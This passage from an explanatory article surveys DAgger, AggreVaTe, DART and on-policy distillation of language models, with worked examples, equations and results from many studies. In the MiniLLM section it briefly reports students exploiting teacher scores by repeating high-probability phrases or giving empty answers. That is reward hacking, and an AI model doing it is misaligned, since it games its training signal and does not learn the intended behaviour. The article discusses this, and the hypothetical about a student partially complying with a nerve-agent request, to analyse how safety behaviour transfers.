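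DAgger also works for language-model agents. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) tested it on fixing software bugs, with a 30-billion-parameter teacher and a smaller student taking turns at random and the teacher giving its action at every turn. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs, students with 4 and 8 billion parameters solved 27.3% and 29.8% respectively, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with on-policy distillation, the strongest alternative tested. Li, Qiang and colleagues argue that a weak student working alone soon ruins a long task, so the teacher ends up labeling hopeless situations, like those of the stuck Mario.

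DAgger doesn't help when the student fails for reasons other than state mismatch. In *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026), cloned models scored 0% on two animal-tracking tasks both before and after DAgger. The paper concludes that the tasks were too hard for the models. That may be right, although 50 rollouts per task is not much data.

### Not all disagreements are equal

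DAgger's loss counts how often the student disagrees with the teacher but doesn't account for the consequences of those disagreements. Ross and Bagnell, two of DAgger's inventors, criticized this in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) with the example of a student learning to drive near a cliff. If the student goes over the edge, the teacher's advice from then on is to go straight, which is very easy to imitate.

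Suppose one student completes a 100-step drive along the cliff but steers slightly differently from the teacher at three steps. Another drives off the cliff at the first step and agrees with the teacher for the remaining 99. Their error rates are 3% and 1%, so the second student does better under DAgger's loss. This is consistent with the guarantee, because u is close to T here, which makes the bound very loose. The same loss would penalize an agent about equally for deleting the wrong folder and for giving a new file a slightly different name.

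Their alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), trains on costs. The student acts until a random moment, tries some action, and hands over to the teacher, which finishes the task. The action's label is the total cost from that moment on. Driving off the cliff gets a very high cost, while a slightly different steering angle gets nearly the same cost as the teacher's choice. The drawbacks are that somebody has to be able to measure costs and that each rollout yields only one training example.

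AggreVaTe can still fail if the teacher is much more capable than the student, because its labels measure what would happen if the teacher took over, while in use the student stays in control. Ross and Bagnell imagine a short, narrow road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safe one. The teacher can drive the short road without trouble, so the labels favor it. A student that can't stay on that road learns to take it anyway and eventually drives off a cliff.

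### Covering more states at lower cost or risk

DAgger also has practical difficulties. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) lists three: human teachers find the labeling tedious, a physical robot may enter dangerous states, and retraining after every round takes a lot of computation.

Their method, DART, leaves the teacher in control but adds random noise to its commands. The noise pushes the robot off course and the teacher corrects it, so the recording includes recoveries. DART measures how the current student's commands differ from the teacher's and adjusts the size and direction of the noise to resemble those errors.

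On four simulated locomotion tasks, DART matched DAgger's performance. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid body, it needed a third of DAgger's computing time. DART's noise reduced the teacher's reward by only 5% during data collection, while the students that DAgger put in control earned 80% less than the teacher. Noise that was equally strong in every direction performed badly.

Four people then taught a real robot to reach a mustard bottle behind other groceries. After 40 demonstrations per method, the robot succeeded 79% of the time with DART and 49% with behavior cloning. With twice as much noise, DART's success rate was 72%, possibly because the noise made the human teachers' job too difficult. Noise also adds only states near the teacher's path, so a student that drifts far from it may still reach states missing from its training data.

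Another approach lets a human decide when to step in. Under ordinary DAgger, a person may turn a steering wheel that has no effect, because the student is driving. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people steer badly without feedback and tend to overcorrect, which degrades the labels. In their human-gated version, the student drives until the human judges the situation unsafe. The human then takes full control and brings the car back to safety. The method adds only the human's actions during these recoveries to the dataset.

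Kelly and colleagues tested three students in a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The cloned student had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger student had one collision and left the road once, and the human-gated student did neither. They warn that this is too little data for firm conclusions.

Their simulations also produced a warning signal. The student was a group of neural networks, and a state counted as risky when the networks disagreed by more than a threshold set from the human's interventions. The student had about 7.5 collisions per kilometer when it started from states above the threshold and 0.6 when it started from states below it. In ThriftyDAgger, which *Physical AI* describes, the robot uses a similar signal and asks for help when its networks disagree or when it estimates that it will probably fail.

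Human gating is still in use. *DeMaVLA* (2026), which presents a model that folds clothes with a real robot, uses it to collect corrections and treats a falling rate of interventions as a sign that less new data is needed. However, this rate only reflects problems that the operator notices, and mistakes the operator misses add no corrections to the dataset. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) points out that, during a long takeover, the human may also move the system far from the states the student would reach.

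### Three assumptions behind the guarantee

A teacher could in principle pass on alignment properties the same way it passes on steering, by showing the student how to behave in whatever situation the student has created. This works only if three assumptions hold.

*The developer can ask the teacher about any state.* This is easier with language models than with people, since a model can respond to any text and doesn't get tired. But the student first has to reach the state. To learn what the teacher would do halfway through a harmful plan, the developer has to let the student get halfway through one, preferably in a simulation.

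DAgger assumes that the teacher gives the right answer in the states the student reaches. Mario's planner could work out a good move from anywhere, but a language model that behaves well in its own states may still give bad advice in a student's. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) objects that DAgger "fully trusts the teacher" and was designed for tasks where a state can be judged locally. An agent's state may include the results of dozens of earlier tool calls, some of them misleading, and the teacher may misread it as easily as the student does.

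DAgger assumes that the student will meet the same states in use as in training. It collects only the states that the student reaches from the starting points and in the environments that the developers chose. If no wind blows during training, students A and B from the car example never leave the road, and DAgger can't tell them apart any better than behavior cloning can. Ross and colleagues trained and tested their kart on a single track, so its perfect record there doesn't show how it would drive on another.

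## On-policy distillation of language models

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's main idea to language models by having the teacher score text that the student wrote. A neural network is a much more convenient teacher than a person because it can score every token of a finished answer in a single pass.

### One training step

The version in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by an AI company, works as follows:

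1. The student writes answers to a batch of prompts, sampling one token at a time.
2. The teacher reads each answer and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token, given everything the student had written up to that point.
3. The training program compares the two models' probabilities at every token.
4. It adjusts the student's parameters slightly to reduce the difference, then starts again with new answers from the updated student.

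DAgger keeps the states from all earlier rounds, whereas this procedure normally uses each batch once. The loss is the imitation loss from the first section with the student as the source of states:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S^{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|y|}D\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n}),\ \pi_S^{\theta}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\big)\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the student's answer, |y| is its length in tokens, and y_{<n} is the part before token n. The answer depends on the student's parameters θ, but most implementations treat it as fixed when they compute the update. Agarwal and colleagues do this because it reduces computation and makes training more stable. The update therefore changes what the student would write in each state of this answer, but does not account for how an early token affects which states come later.

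Suppose the prompt asks how many packs of three pens make 12 pens, and the student begins its answer with "12 × 3" instead of "12 ÷ 3". Each token in the answer is scored by dividing the teacher's probability for that token by the student's and taking the logarithm.

| Token written | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.10 |
| × | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 |
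| 3 | 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.11 |

A positive score makes the student more likely to write that token in that state again, and a negative score makes it less likely. Negating the average score gives 1.08, an estimate of the reverse KL over these three tokens. Nearly all the correction falls on the multiplication sign. The 3 is hardly penalized because it is an obvious continuation of "12 ×".

Thinking Machines shows the same pattern in a student's answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the question as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The phrases that began this reasoning got large penalties, but the wrong final answer got none because it followed predictably from them.

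These scores show that the multiplication sign was a bad choice but not what should replace it. Song and Zheng point out that when the update lowers a token, the others rise in proportion to the probability the student already gives them. The next table shows the changes to the *logits*, the numbers that a network converts into probabilities, if the student's only options for the second token are three arithmetic signs. These changes are not yet scaled by the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

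| Option | Student | Teacher | Change from the single score | Change from full reverse KL | Change from full forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| × | 0.50 | 0.02 | −1.61 | −0.40 | −0.48 |
| + | 0.40 | 0.03 | +1.29 | −0.07 | −0.37 |
| ÷ | 0.10 | 0.95 | +0.32 | +0.47 | +0.85 |

With only the single score, the plus sign gains four times as much as the correct division sign, whereas with the teacher's full list of probabilities, the division sign gains and the other two fall. The single-score update still equals the reverse KL update on average, because the student writes the division sign in about one answer in ten and then receives a score of +2.25. The single-score update is noisier but saves memory.

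### From translation to current models

*Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning* (Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues, 2020) applied DAgger to text distillation. Lin and colleagues recognized that the dominant method at the time, training a student on translations written by the teacher, was behavior cloning. Their method, ImitKD, gradually replaced these fixed translations with the student's own and used the teacher's next-token choices as targets.

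The ImitKD paper first tested whether the teacher could help in the student's states. On BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, a small, fast network scored 28.6 and a large teacher scored 33.8. When the small network began each translation and the teacher completed it, the score was 31.4, which closed about half of the gap. Students trained with ImitKD scored 1.4 to 4.8 points higher than students trained without a teacher, and ran up to 14 times faster than the teacher.

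Agarwal and colleagues' version, GKD, needed no fixed text if the student could already write passable answers. On grade-school math problems, training only on the student's own solutions beat every mixture that included fixed solutions. On news summarization, on-policy training with 5% of the articles and no human-written summaries beat ordinary distillation with all of the articles and their summaries. The best divergence varied by task. Reverse KL did much better than forward KL for general instruction following, while forward KL worked well for math.

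Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, also accounted for the effect of each token on later states. They minimized the reverse KL between the two models' distributions over complete answers, which means that each token's score includes the scores of all the tokens after it:

$$R_n=\sum_{m=n}^{|y|}\ln\frac{\pi_T(y_m\mid x,y_{<m})}{\pi_S(y_m\mid x,y_{<m})}$$

In the example with the pens, the harmless first token "12" would now score 0.10 − 3.22 − 0.11 = −3.23, because a mistake happened to follow it. Such accidents average out over many answers, but the updates are much noisier. Gu and colleagues also found that students learned to exploit the scores. Some repeated phrases to which the teacher assigned high probability, and others gave empty answers, since a short answer accumulates fewer negative scores. Their remedies included giving the teacher a 20% weight in choosing each token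 and correcting the scores for length.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that ignoring later states is simpler and more stable. Thinking Machines tried including later tokens in the score and saw no improvement.

Some of Gu and colleagues' students scored higher than their teachers. On one set of instructions, a student with 760 million parameters scored 37.7 for overlap with reference answers, while its teacher, which was twice as large, scored 31.8. Gu and colleagues suggest that the teacher had exposure bias because it had trained only on fixed text, but they did not test this explanation separately. However, when GPT-4 graded the answers on three other test sets, the same student did better than its teacher on one and worse on two.

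Developers now also use on-policy distillation to combine several specialized models into one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, then distilling them into a single student with reverse KL. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach with twelve specialists, using the full list of teacher probabilities. *Motif 3* (2026) used seven specialists and only one score for each token.

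The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with two teachers, one expert in helpfulness, safety and conversation, and the other in reasoning and agent tasks. The type of task determined which teacher scored an answer. In a setup like this, the safety expert can correct the student's behavior as an agent only if that expert scores the student's answers on some agent tasks.

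### Cheaper reasoning and restored behavior

In Thinking Machines' main experiment, the student was Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion parameters. After training on 400,000 solutions written by a stronger model, it solved 60% of AIME'24, a set of competition math problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. Thinking Machines estimates that reaching 70% with more teacher-written solutions would have required about 2 million of them. On that estimate, on-policy distillation used a ninth of the compute if the solutions already existed, and a thirtieth if a teacher had to write them first.

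The estimate extrapolates a trend to five times as much data as Thinking Machines used, so the savings are uncertain. The Qwen3 Technical Report gives measured results for both reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, starting from a student that scored 55.0%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, presumably not counting those used to train the teacher.

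On-policy distillation takes less compute than reinforcement learning in large part because the teacher scores every token, while reinforcement learning typically gives one grade per answer. To compare the two directly, Thinking Machines trained a base model with reinforcement learning, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached its teacher's level in 7 to 10 times fewer steps and with 50 to 100 times less compute than reinforcement learning had taken. Reinforcement learning still had to discover the good strategies first, so the result does not show that distillation could replace it.

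In another test, the student trained on a single math prompt, generating 5,120 different answers to it, and roughly matched the teacher on AIME'24. A small set of prompts can therefore be enough to transfer a skill.

Another experiment is more relevant to alignment because it restored behavior that later training had damaged. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B, which already followed instructions well, on internal company documents. To protect its existing behavior, they mixed in answers that the original model had written to general chat prompts. The model learned about the company but became worse at following instructions, and no mixture fully prevented this.

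They then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher for on-policy distillation on general chat prompts, which had nothing to do with the company.

| Model | Company knowledge | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The student recovered most of its instruction following and kept what it had learned about the company. Developers could use an overseen model in this way to restore tested behavior in a derived one without repeating the original training. But ordinary chat prompts contain plenty of instructions, so the distillation covered the states relevant to instruction following. The experiment did not measure refusals, and the same procedure might not restore a refusal that only rare prompts trigger.

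Thinking Machines blames the original loss on off-policy training. As evidence, they report that even training Qwen3-32B on a fixed set of its own answers made it worse at following instructions. They suggest that each finite batch differs slightly from what the model would write on average, so the first updates change the model, and the remaining answers no longer match what it would write. They write that any practical learning rate causes this damage, but they present a run with only one.

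### Separating the source of the text from other choices

Most comparisons of on-policy and off-policy training change several things at once. Piskorz and colleagues separately varied the source of the training text, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter students on medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They trained a specialized teacher for each task and ran every configuration three times.

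The best average accuracy was 72% when the student wrote the text and 73% when the teacher did. Forward KL gave 71–73% in every combination of text source and learning rate, while reverse KL gave 35–72%.

To measure forgetting, Piskorz and colleagues gave the students seven tests unrelated to their training. At the lower learning rate, the average score changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. At a rate five times higher, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, and the source of the text made only a modest difference. With forward KL, the lower rate prevented most of this forgetting without reducing accuracy on the trained task.

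The higher learning rate hurt performance on the instruction-following test that Thinking Machines had used, among others, so a lower rate might have prevented some of the damage in their experiments too. This is only a guess, because learning new facts from documents may require larger changes to a model than learning to solve puzzles does.

Piskorz and colleagues also shifted the text gradually from the kind the teacher favored to the kind the student favored. At the lower learning rate, forward KL's accuracy on Countdown varied by only 5.2 points across this range. Reverse KL's accuracy depended heavily on which model wrote the text. On the medical questions, at the same learning rate, it was 69.3% with the student's text and 5.7% with the teacher's, although the second figure varied a lot between runs. A developer who tested only one of the two divergences could therefore misjudge how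 much on-policy text matters.

### The gradient argument

Piskorz and colleagues explain this difference by how each loss changes with the student's logits. If z_v is the logit for token v, then in any given state

$$\frac{\partial D_{\text{forward}}}{\partial z_v}=\pi_S(v)-\pi_T(v)$$

$$\frac{\partial D_{\text{reverse}}}{\partial z_v}=\pi_S(v)\left[\ln\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}-D_{\text{reverse}}\right]$$

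Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient, as shown in the last two columns of the sign table. The forward KL gradient is the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities, so it always lies between −1 and 1 and is nonzero wherever the two models disagree.

The reverse expression is multiplied by the student's own probability, so it is close to zero for tokens the student rarely writes. Suppose the student gave the division sign a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.10, and the plus sign took up the difference. Forward KL would still raise the division sign's logit by 0.95, but reverse KL would raise it by only 0.01. Text written by the teacher contains many tokens that the student would rarely choose, and reverse KL does little to make the student choose them. It works mainly by lowering the probability of tokens the student overuses, which appear in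 the student's own text.

Reverse KL can also produce very large updates. If the student splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the teacher gives one of them probability δ, the size of the reverse expression is ¼ ln((1 − δ)/δ). This is 1.1 for δ = 0.01 and 3.5 for δ = 0.000001, and it grows without limit as δ approaches zero. The size of the forward expression never exceeds 0.5 in this example. A few extreme disagreements between student and teacher can therefore dominate a reverse KL update.

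Suppose two sources of text produce answer distributions with a total variation distance of V, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. One theorem shows that the average forward KL updates then differ by at most 2√2·B·V, where B measures how strongly the parameters affect the logits. A second shows that reverse KL has no comparable bound in general, because a tiny change in the text can add a state where the two models disagree enormously.

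The theorems concern a single update and don't guarantee that two training runs will end in similar places. The forward bound is also weak when student and teacher write very different answers, because V is then close to 1. But the experiments fit the argument. When Piskorz and colleagues removed a cap on update size, reverse KL became much worse while forward KL remained effective.

A low on-policy loss does not prove that the student writes well. When students were trained with forward KL on their own text, much of their writing on science and medical questions became almost random in the early steps. The teacher's predictions after this text were also nearly random, so the two models' predictions were close and the loss was small. The answers then became coherent from the beginning onward, as better early tokens led to states where the teacher's predictions were informative.

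### Harder puzzles and longer answers

On-policy text did have a clear advantage on harder problems. Piskorz and colleagues trained students on Countdown puzzles with three numbers and tested them on puzzles with four. Training on student-written text gave 10–15% higher accuracy with both forward and reverse KL. This fits the theory of compounding error, since harder puzzles probably lead to more mistakes and unfamiliar partial solutions, but the study does not test that explanation.

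The advantage did not reliably last through further training. After 300 steps of reinforcement learning on the four-number puzzles, the best models were ones that had trained on the teacher's text, even though they gave almost no correct answers before reinforcement learning.

The main experiments also used short answers, averaging 94 to 135 tokens. Piskorz and colleagues ran one comparison with longer answers, on math problems where the teacher's answers averaged 622 tokens. On-policy text with reverse KL did best, raising accuracy from 53.1% to 59.0%, but they ran each configuration only once.

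These experiments can isolate the effect of the text's source, which Thinking Machines' comparisons cannot. But no student had more than 1.5 billion parameters or wrote more than about 2,000 tokens of reasoning. The near tie (72% versus 73%) is therefore weak evidence about agents that work for hours, where theory gives more reason to expect errors to compound. Accuracy also doesn't measure other differences, such as whether the student picks up incidental habits like answering in Spanish.

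### A student that outscored its degraded teacher

*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) puts more weight on where the states come from. Nie deliberately damaged a small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, by training it too aggressively on grade-school math solutions, then used it as the only teacher for a student that wrote its own partial answers.

| Model | Grade-school math | Truthfulness | General knowledge |
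|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.8% | 30.0% | 43.6% |
| Damaged teacher | 42.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Student | 46.6% | 27.5% | 43.0% |

The student did better than its teacher on all three tests. Nie's explanation is that a model can provide good guidance on the next few words even if its own complete answers go wrong. A student that receives this guidance only in its own states might then benefit from it without reproducing the teacher's bad answers.

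A simpler explanation is that the student presumably started as a copy of the original model and changed less than the teacher had. Its scores on truthfulness and general knowledge lie between those of the teacher and the original model, as expected if it took on only part of the damage. The student beat the original model only in math, by 1.8 points. All the math scores are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a test of 500 questions, and a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

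Separating the two explanations would require a second student trained for equally long on text written by the damaged teacher. Nie did not include one, so the study shows that a student need not inherit all of its teacher's faults, but it does not show that on-policy states are the reason. Piskorz and colleagues included this comparison, but their teachers were all good at the task.

Nie's successful method also differed from standard on-policy distillation. The teacher wrote short continuations of the student's partial answers, and the student learned to reproduce them. When Nie trained the student only to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, its math score collapsed to 4.0%. Other developers use next-token matching successfully, so the small model or the implementation may have caused the collapse.

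*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) provides better evidence that a teacher can be useful even when its own answers are wrong. A teacher that had received additional training improved its student even on a set of problems where the teacher got every answer wrong, while a teacher trained by the same recipe as the student gave no useful improvement even on problems where it got every answer right. The students evidently learned something from the probabilities the teacher assigned before the final answer that was not apparent from its final answers.

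## When the teacher's answers cannot be relied on

A teacher can therefore help with problems it cannot solve, as long as its token probabilities are a useful training signal in the states the student reaches. DAgger's guarantee assumes that they are. With language models, this assumption can fail because the student's text is so unlike the teacher's own that the teacher's predictions about it are mostly noise, or because the task is too hard for the teacher.

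### Guidance far from the teacher's path

Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, built a small test that let them control how far the student strays from the teacher's path. A point moves across a plane for up to 50 steps. The teacher is a small neural network that has learned to steer the point to one target. The student starts out steering it to another, and on-policy distillation has to redirect the student toward the teacher's target. The directions of the two targets differ by 30 to 90 degrees. At wider angles, more of the student's early rollouts pass through parts of the plane that the teacher rarely visits, where its moves are unreliable.

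Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of scoring the student's moves. Token-level scoring, which Thinking Machines uses, is based only on the two models' probabilities for each move. Sequence-level scoring, as in MiniLLM, also adds the scores of all later moves. At 30 and 45 degrees, both methods brought the student to the teacher's target. At 60 degrees and above, sequence-level scoring failed, while token-level scoring stayed stable.

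A short calculation shows how later moves can do so much damage. Suppose the teacher's score at step k contains a random error with standard deviation δk, so that scores become less reliable as the rollout goes on. With token-level scoring, the typical error in the first move's score is δ. With sequence-level scoring, the errors of all T steps add up, and the variance of their sum is

$$\delta^2\sum_{k=1}^{T}k^2=\delta^2\,\frac{T(T+1)(2T+1)}{6}$$

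For 50 steps this is 42,925δ², so the typical error is about 207δ. Zhang and colleagues assumed this pattern of errors rather than measuring it. They also ran the test with a mathematically optimal teacher, whose moves are right everywhere on the plane. Sequence-level scoring then worked, only slightly more slowly than token-level scoring. Distance from the teacher's path was therefore harmful only when the teacher's moves there were unreliable.

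### Drift in long answers

In language models, the student tends to drift further from the teacher as its answer gets longer. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, tested whether a teacher can still help late in a long answer. They collected a small student model's answers to math problems, kept those longer than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points and let the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of the student's text, the teacher's continuations were correct 37 percentage points more often than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, the advantage was only 2 points. Some of this decline may occur because a late takeover leaves the teacher fewer tokens in which to start again.

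Training on very long answers also caused problems. Li and colleagues tried six maximum lengths from 500 to 15,000 tokens, and limits of 3,000 and 7,000 produced the best students. At 10,000 and 15,000, training became unstable in the later stages. With the longest limit, the student's choices became erratic first at the ends of its answers, then closer to the beginning as training continued. Zhang and colleagues trained students on only one tenth of each answer. Early and middle tenths worked best, while training on late ones could leave the student worse than before training.

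The drift can also grow from one round of training to the next. If the teacher's scores barely penalize a bad habit, such as repeating a phrase, the habit carries over into the student's next batch of answers. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation*, looked for this effect by having the teacher complete two beginnings of an answer for each prompt, one written by the student and one by the teacher. A separate model graded the reasoning. By the end of ordinary on-policy distillation, the completion of the student's beginning got a clearly lower grade on up to about 24% of prompts. This share had grown steadily during training, even though the training was meant to make the student more like the teacher.

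### A better teacher that did not help

A teacher can fail to improve a student even when it is better at the task. Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with two teachers. One was the same model after further reinforcement learning on math, and the other was a related 7-billion-parameter model that scored slightly higher than the first. The student closed more than 80% of the gap to the first teacher but learned nothing useful from the second.

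In the reverse experiment, the model with the extra reinforcement learning was the student and its own earlier version was the teacher. The student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. It fell to about the same level with the 7-billion-parameter model as the teacher, even though that model scored higher than the student. On-policy distillation evidently pulls the student toward the teacher's way of working through a problem, even when that makes the student's answers worse.

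Li and colleagues propose two conditions for success. First, the teacher and student should already reason in similar ways, measured by how many tokens the two models share among their 16 most likely choices. This overlap rose from about 72% to over 91% in the successful run but hardly changed in the failed one. Second, the teacher must have knowledge that the student has not already seen in training. In both the DeepSeek and Qwen model families, teachers with extra reinforcement learning helped much more than larger teachers from the student's own training pipeline. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* reports a similar result for a teacher trained by the student's own recipe. The second condition is hard to apply in advance, however, because a developer usually has to try a teacher to find out whether it has anything to add.

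Given one correct and one incorrect answer by the student, the unsuccessful 7-billion-parameter teacher still gave the correct one a higher average score about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the successful teacher. A developer who checked only whether a teacher prefers good answers to bad ones would therefore have approved both. Li and colleagues suspect that the larger teacher's corrections to individual tokens pulled the student's parameters in conflicting directions and partly canceled out, but they did not test this.

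### How often the scores mislead

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, tried to count how often a teacher pushes the student the wrong way. They averaged the token scores for each answer and counted a conflict whenever a correct answer had a negative average or an incorrect one had a positive average. Over the course of training, 49% of answers counted as conflicts for a Qwen student and 68% for a DeepSeek student.

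Most of these conflicts are probably harmless. The expected score of a student's own text is the negative of the reverse KL, so it is never positive. In the two experiments, 94% and 92% of all answers had negative average scores, so most correct answers would count as conflicts with almost any teacher. Incorrect answers with positive averages can make up at most 6% and 8% of the total, so at least 43 of the 49 percentage points, and 61 of the 68, must be correct answers with negative averages. Subtracting the same constant from every score leaves the expected update unchanged, so a negative score need not discourage the student from repeating a correct answer, as long as correct answers score higher than incorrect ones.

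Gan and colleagues also trained students on different subsets of the answers. These are the results for a student with 8 billion parameters:

| Answers used for training | Average on seven math tests |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.3% |
| All | 44.3% |
| Only the conflicts | 43.4% |
| All except correct answers with negative scores | 45.3% |
| All except incorrect answers with positive scores | 45.8% |
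| All except both kinds of conflict | 49.4% |

The student trained only on conflicts did almost as well as the one trained on everything, so the supposedly misleading guidance was mostly useful. Removing all conflicts still added 5 points, and the gains with two other students were similar. But the filter needs an answer key. It keeps only correct answers with positive scores and incorrect answers with negative scores, so training on them makes correct answers more likely and incorrect ones less likely, much as reinforcement learning would. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the answer key rather than from better use of the teacher. For alignment properties, a developer would need some other way to decide which answers were good.

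Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, examined the teacher's guidance token by token. Where the student had several possible next tokens, they let it finish the answer many times from each one and recorded how often it succeeded. They then calculated the update that would most increase the student's chance of success. For each token, this update is the student's probability of choosing it multiplied by the difference between its success rate and the average.

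In the earlier example with the packs of pens, the student chose the multiplication sign with probability 0.50, the plus sign with 0.40 and the division sign with 0.10. Suppose it succeeds 10% of the time after either wrong sign and 90% after the right one, for an average of 18%. The ideal changes are then −0.04, −0.03 and +0.07, while the full reverse KL update was −0.40, −0.07 and +0.47. Armandpour and colleagues compare two such updates by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Here it is 0.95, so the teacher's guidance points in nearly the ideal direction.

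Real guidance was much less accurate. The experiment covered two small Qwen students and eight teachers, of which three were larger models and five were copies of the student that could see a worked solution.

| Student and test | Cosine on correct answers | Cosine on incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, reading questions | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, reading questions | 0.001 | 0.058 |
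| 0.6 billion parameters, general knowledge | 0.009 | 0.048 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, general knowledge | 0.012 | 0.028 |

The teacher's guidance was better on answers that were wrong, although the difference in the last row could be due to chance. Armandpour and colleagues explain that on a failing attempt, the ideal update and the teacher both push the student away from its current course. When the student is already succeeding, the ideal update is weaker and the teacher's guidance matches it less closely. But all the averages are small. If every choice were between two tokens, the cosine could only be 1 or −1, and an average of 0.058 would mean that the teacher pointed the right way about 53% of the time. Errors in the estimated success rates push the averages toward zero, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

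This is encouraging for on-policy distillation, because it suggests a teacher helps most where the student needs it. It is also compatible with the poor guidance late in long answers, because a wrong answer to a reading question, after a couple of hundred tokens of reasoning, may still look like something the teacher could have written. That is much less likely after 16,000 tokens of failed attempts. In these shorter answers, guidance improved slightly toward the end. Four competition math problems with answers of 5,000 to 30,000 tokens also showed better guidance on failing attempts, but four problems are too few to settle the question. The navigation test varied how unfamiliar the teacher was with the student's situation, and sorting answers into right and wrong does not measure that.

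### Shorter and guided rollouts

The simplest remedy is to cut the student's answers short. Token-level scoring does not need a final answer, so Zhang and colleagues trained on only the first 10% of the maximum length, or 1,536 tokens. For one pair of models, average math accuracy was 53.3%, compared with 54.8% for full answers, and training took 5.3 hours instead of 29.7. For another pair, short answers did slightly better than full ones, at 74.1% compared with 73.0%. Starting with short answers and gradually lengthening them matched or slightly beat full-length training for both pairs and took about 10 hours.

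Early stopping works only if the beginning of a rollout contains what the student needs to learn. In a second control task, the point had to go around an obstacle on its way to the target. Students that trained on the first quarter of each rollout succeeded 93% of the time, and those that trained on the first fifth never did. With gradual lengthening, students succeeded 100% of the time. Similarly, if an AI agent has to decide at the end of a long job whether to delete the only backup, a student that trains on only the first tenth of such jobs gets no guidance about that decision.

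Chen and colleagues instead let the teacher influence what the student writes during training. The probability of each token v is proportional to

$$\pi_S(v)^{1-\eta}\;\pi_T(v)^{\eta}$$

where η = 0 gives the student's own choices and η = 1 the teacher's. In the example with the pens, a mixture with η = 0.5 picks the division sign about 60% of the time, up from 10% for the student alone. Running both models at every token would be slow, so Chen and colleagues train a third model to imitate the mixture.

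With a 4-billion-parameter student, this method raised average accuracy on eight math tests from 28.5% to 35.4%. It also shortened the answers from about 16,300 tokens to 9,600, which suggests that ordinary on-policy distillation had made them needlessly long. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student, accuracy rose only from 16.1% to 17.5%. The method gives up some of the advantage of on-policy training, because a student that gets help makes fewer mistakes and so gets less practice at recovering from them.

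Another option is to bring the student and teacher closer together before on-policy distillation begins. Li and colleagues first trained a student on 200,000 of the teacher's answers, and it continued to outperform a student that had skipped this stage. The extra training data may explain part of this advantage. Using prompts in the format used in the teacher's training also helped, although this changed only the wording around the math problems.

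### Answers nobody has tested

All these experiments use tasks with known answers, so researchers can check when the teacher is wrong. For refusals and harm avoidance, developers often rely on earlier tests of the teacher. But testers mostly give the teacher prompts and judge what it writes, so their tests cover states that the teacher itself reaches. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores another model's half-finished answers, and it may never have been tested on how well it does that.

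Suppose a teacher refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent 99.9% of the time, while the student begins to comply half the time. The first word of compliance gets a score of ln(0.001/0.5), or about −6.2. This is a strong correction, in a state that testers have covered well. But if the student has already written half the recipe, the teacher has to score a kind of text it almost never produces. It might strongly favor breaking off, or it might give the next ingredient a high probability, and tests of its refusals would not show which.

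For simple refusals, correcting the student at the first word may be enough. This correction is less likely to protect against an agent that goes wrong gradually, through a series of steps that each look reasonable given the previous one. A developer could check this by collecting the student's partial rollouts during training, letting the teacher finish them, and having people judge the results. Li et al. and Chen et al. already do the first two steps for math.

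### Teachers weaker than their students

The other problem arises when the task is beyond the teacher even in familiar states. People may face it when they supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI proposed studying this with a small model in the role of the human supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe an experiment with three steps:

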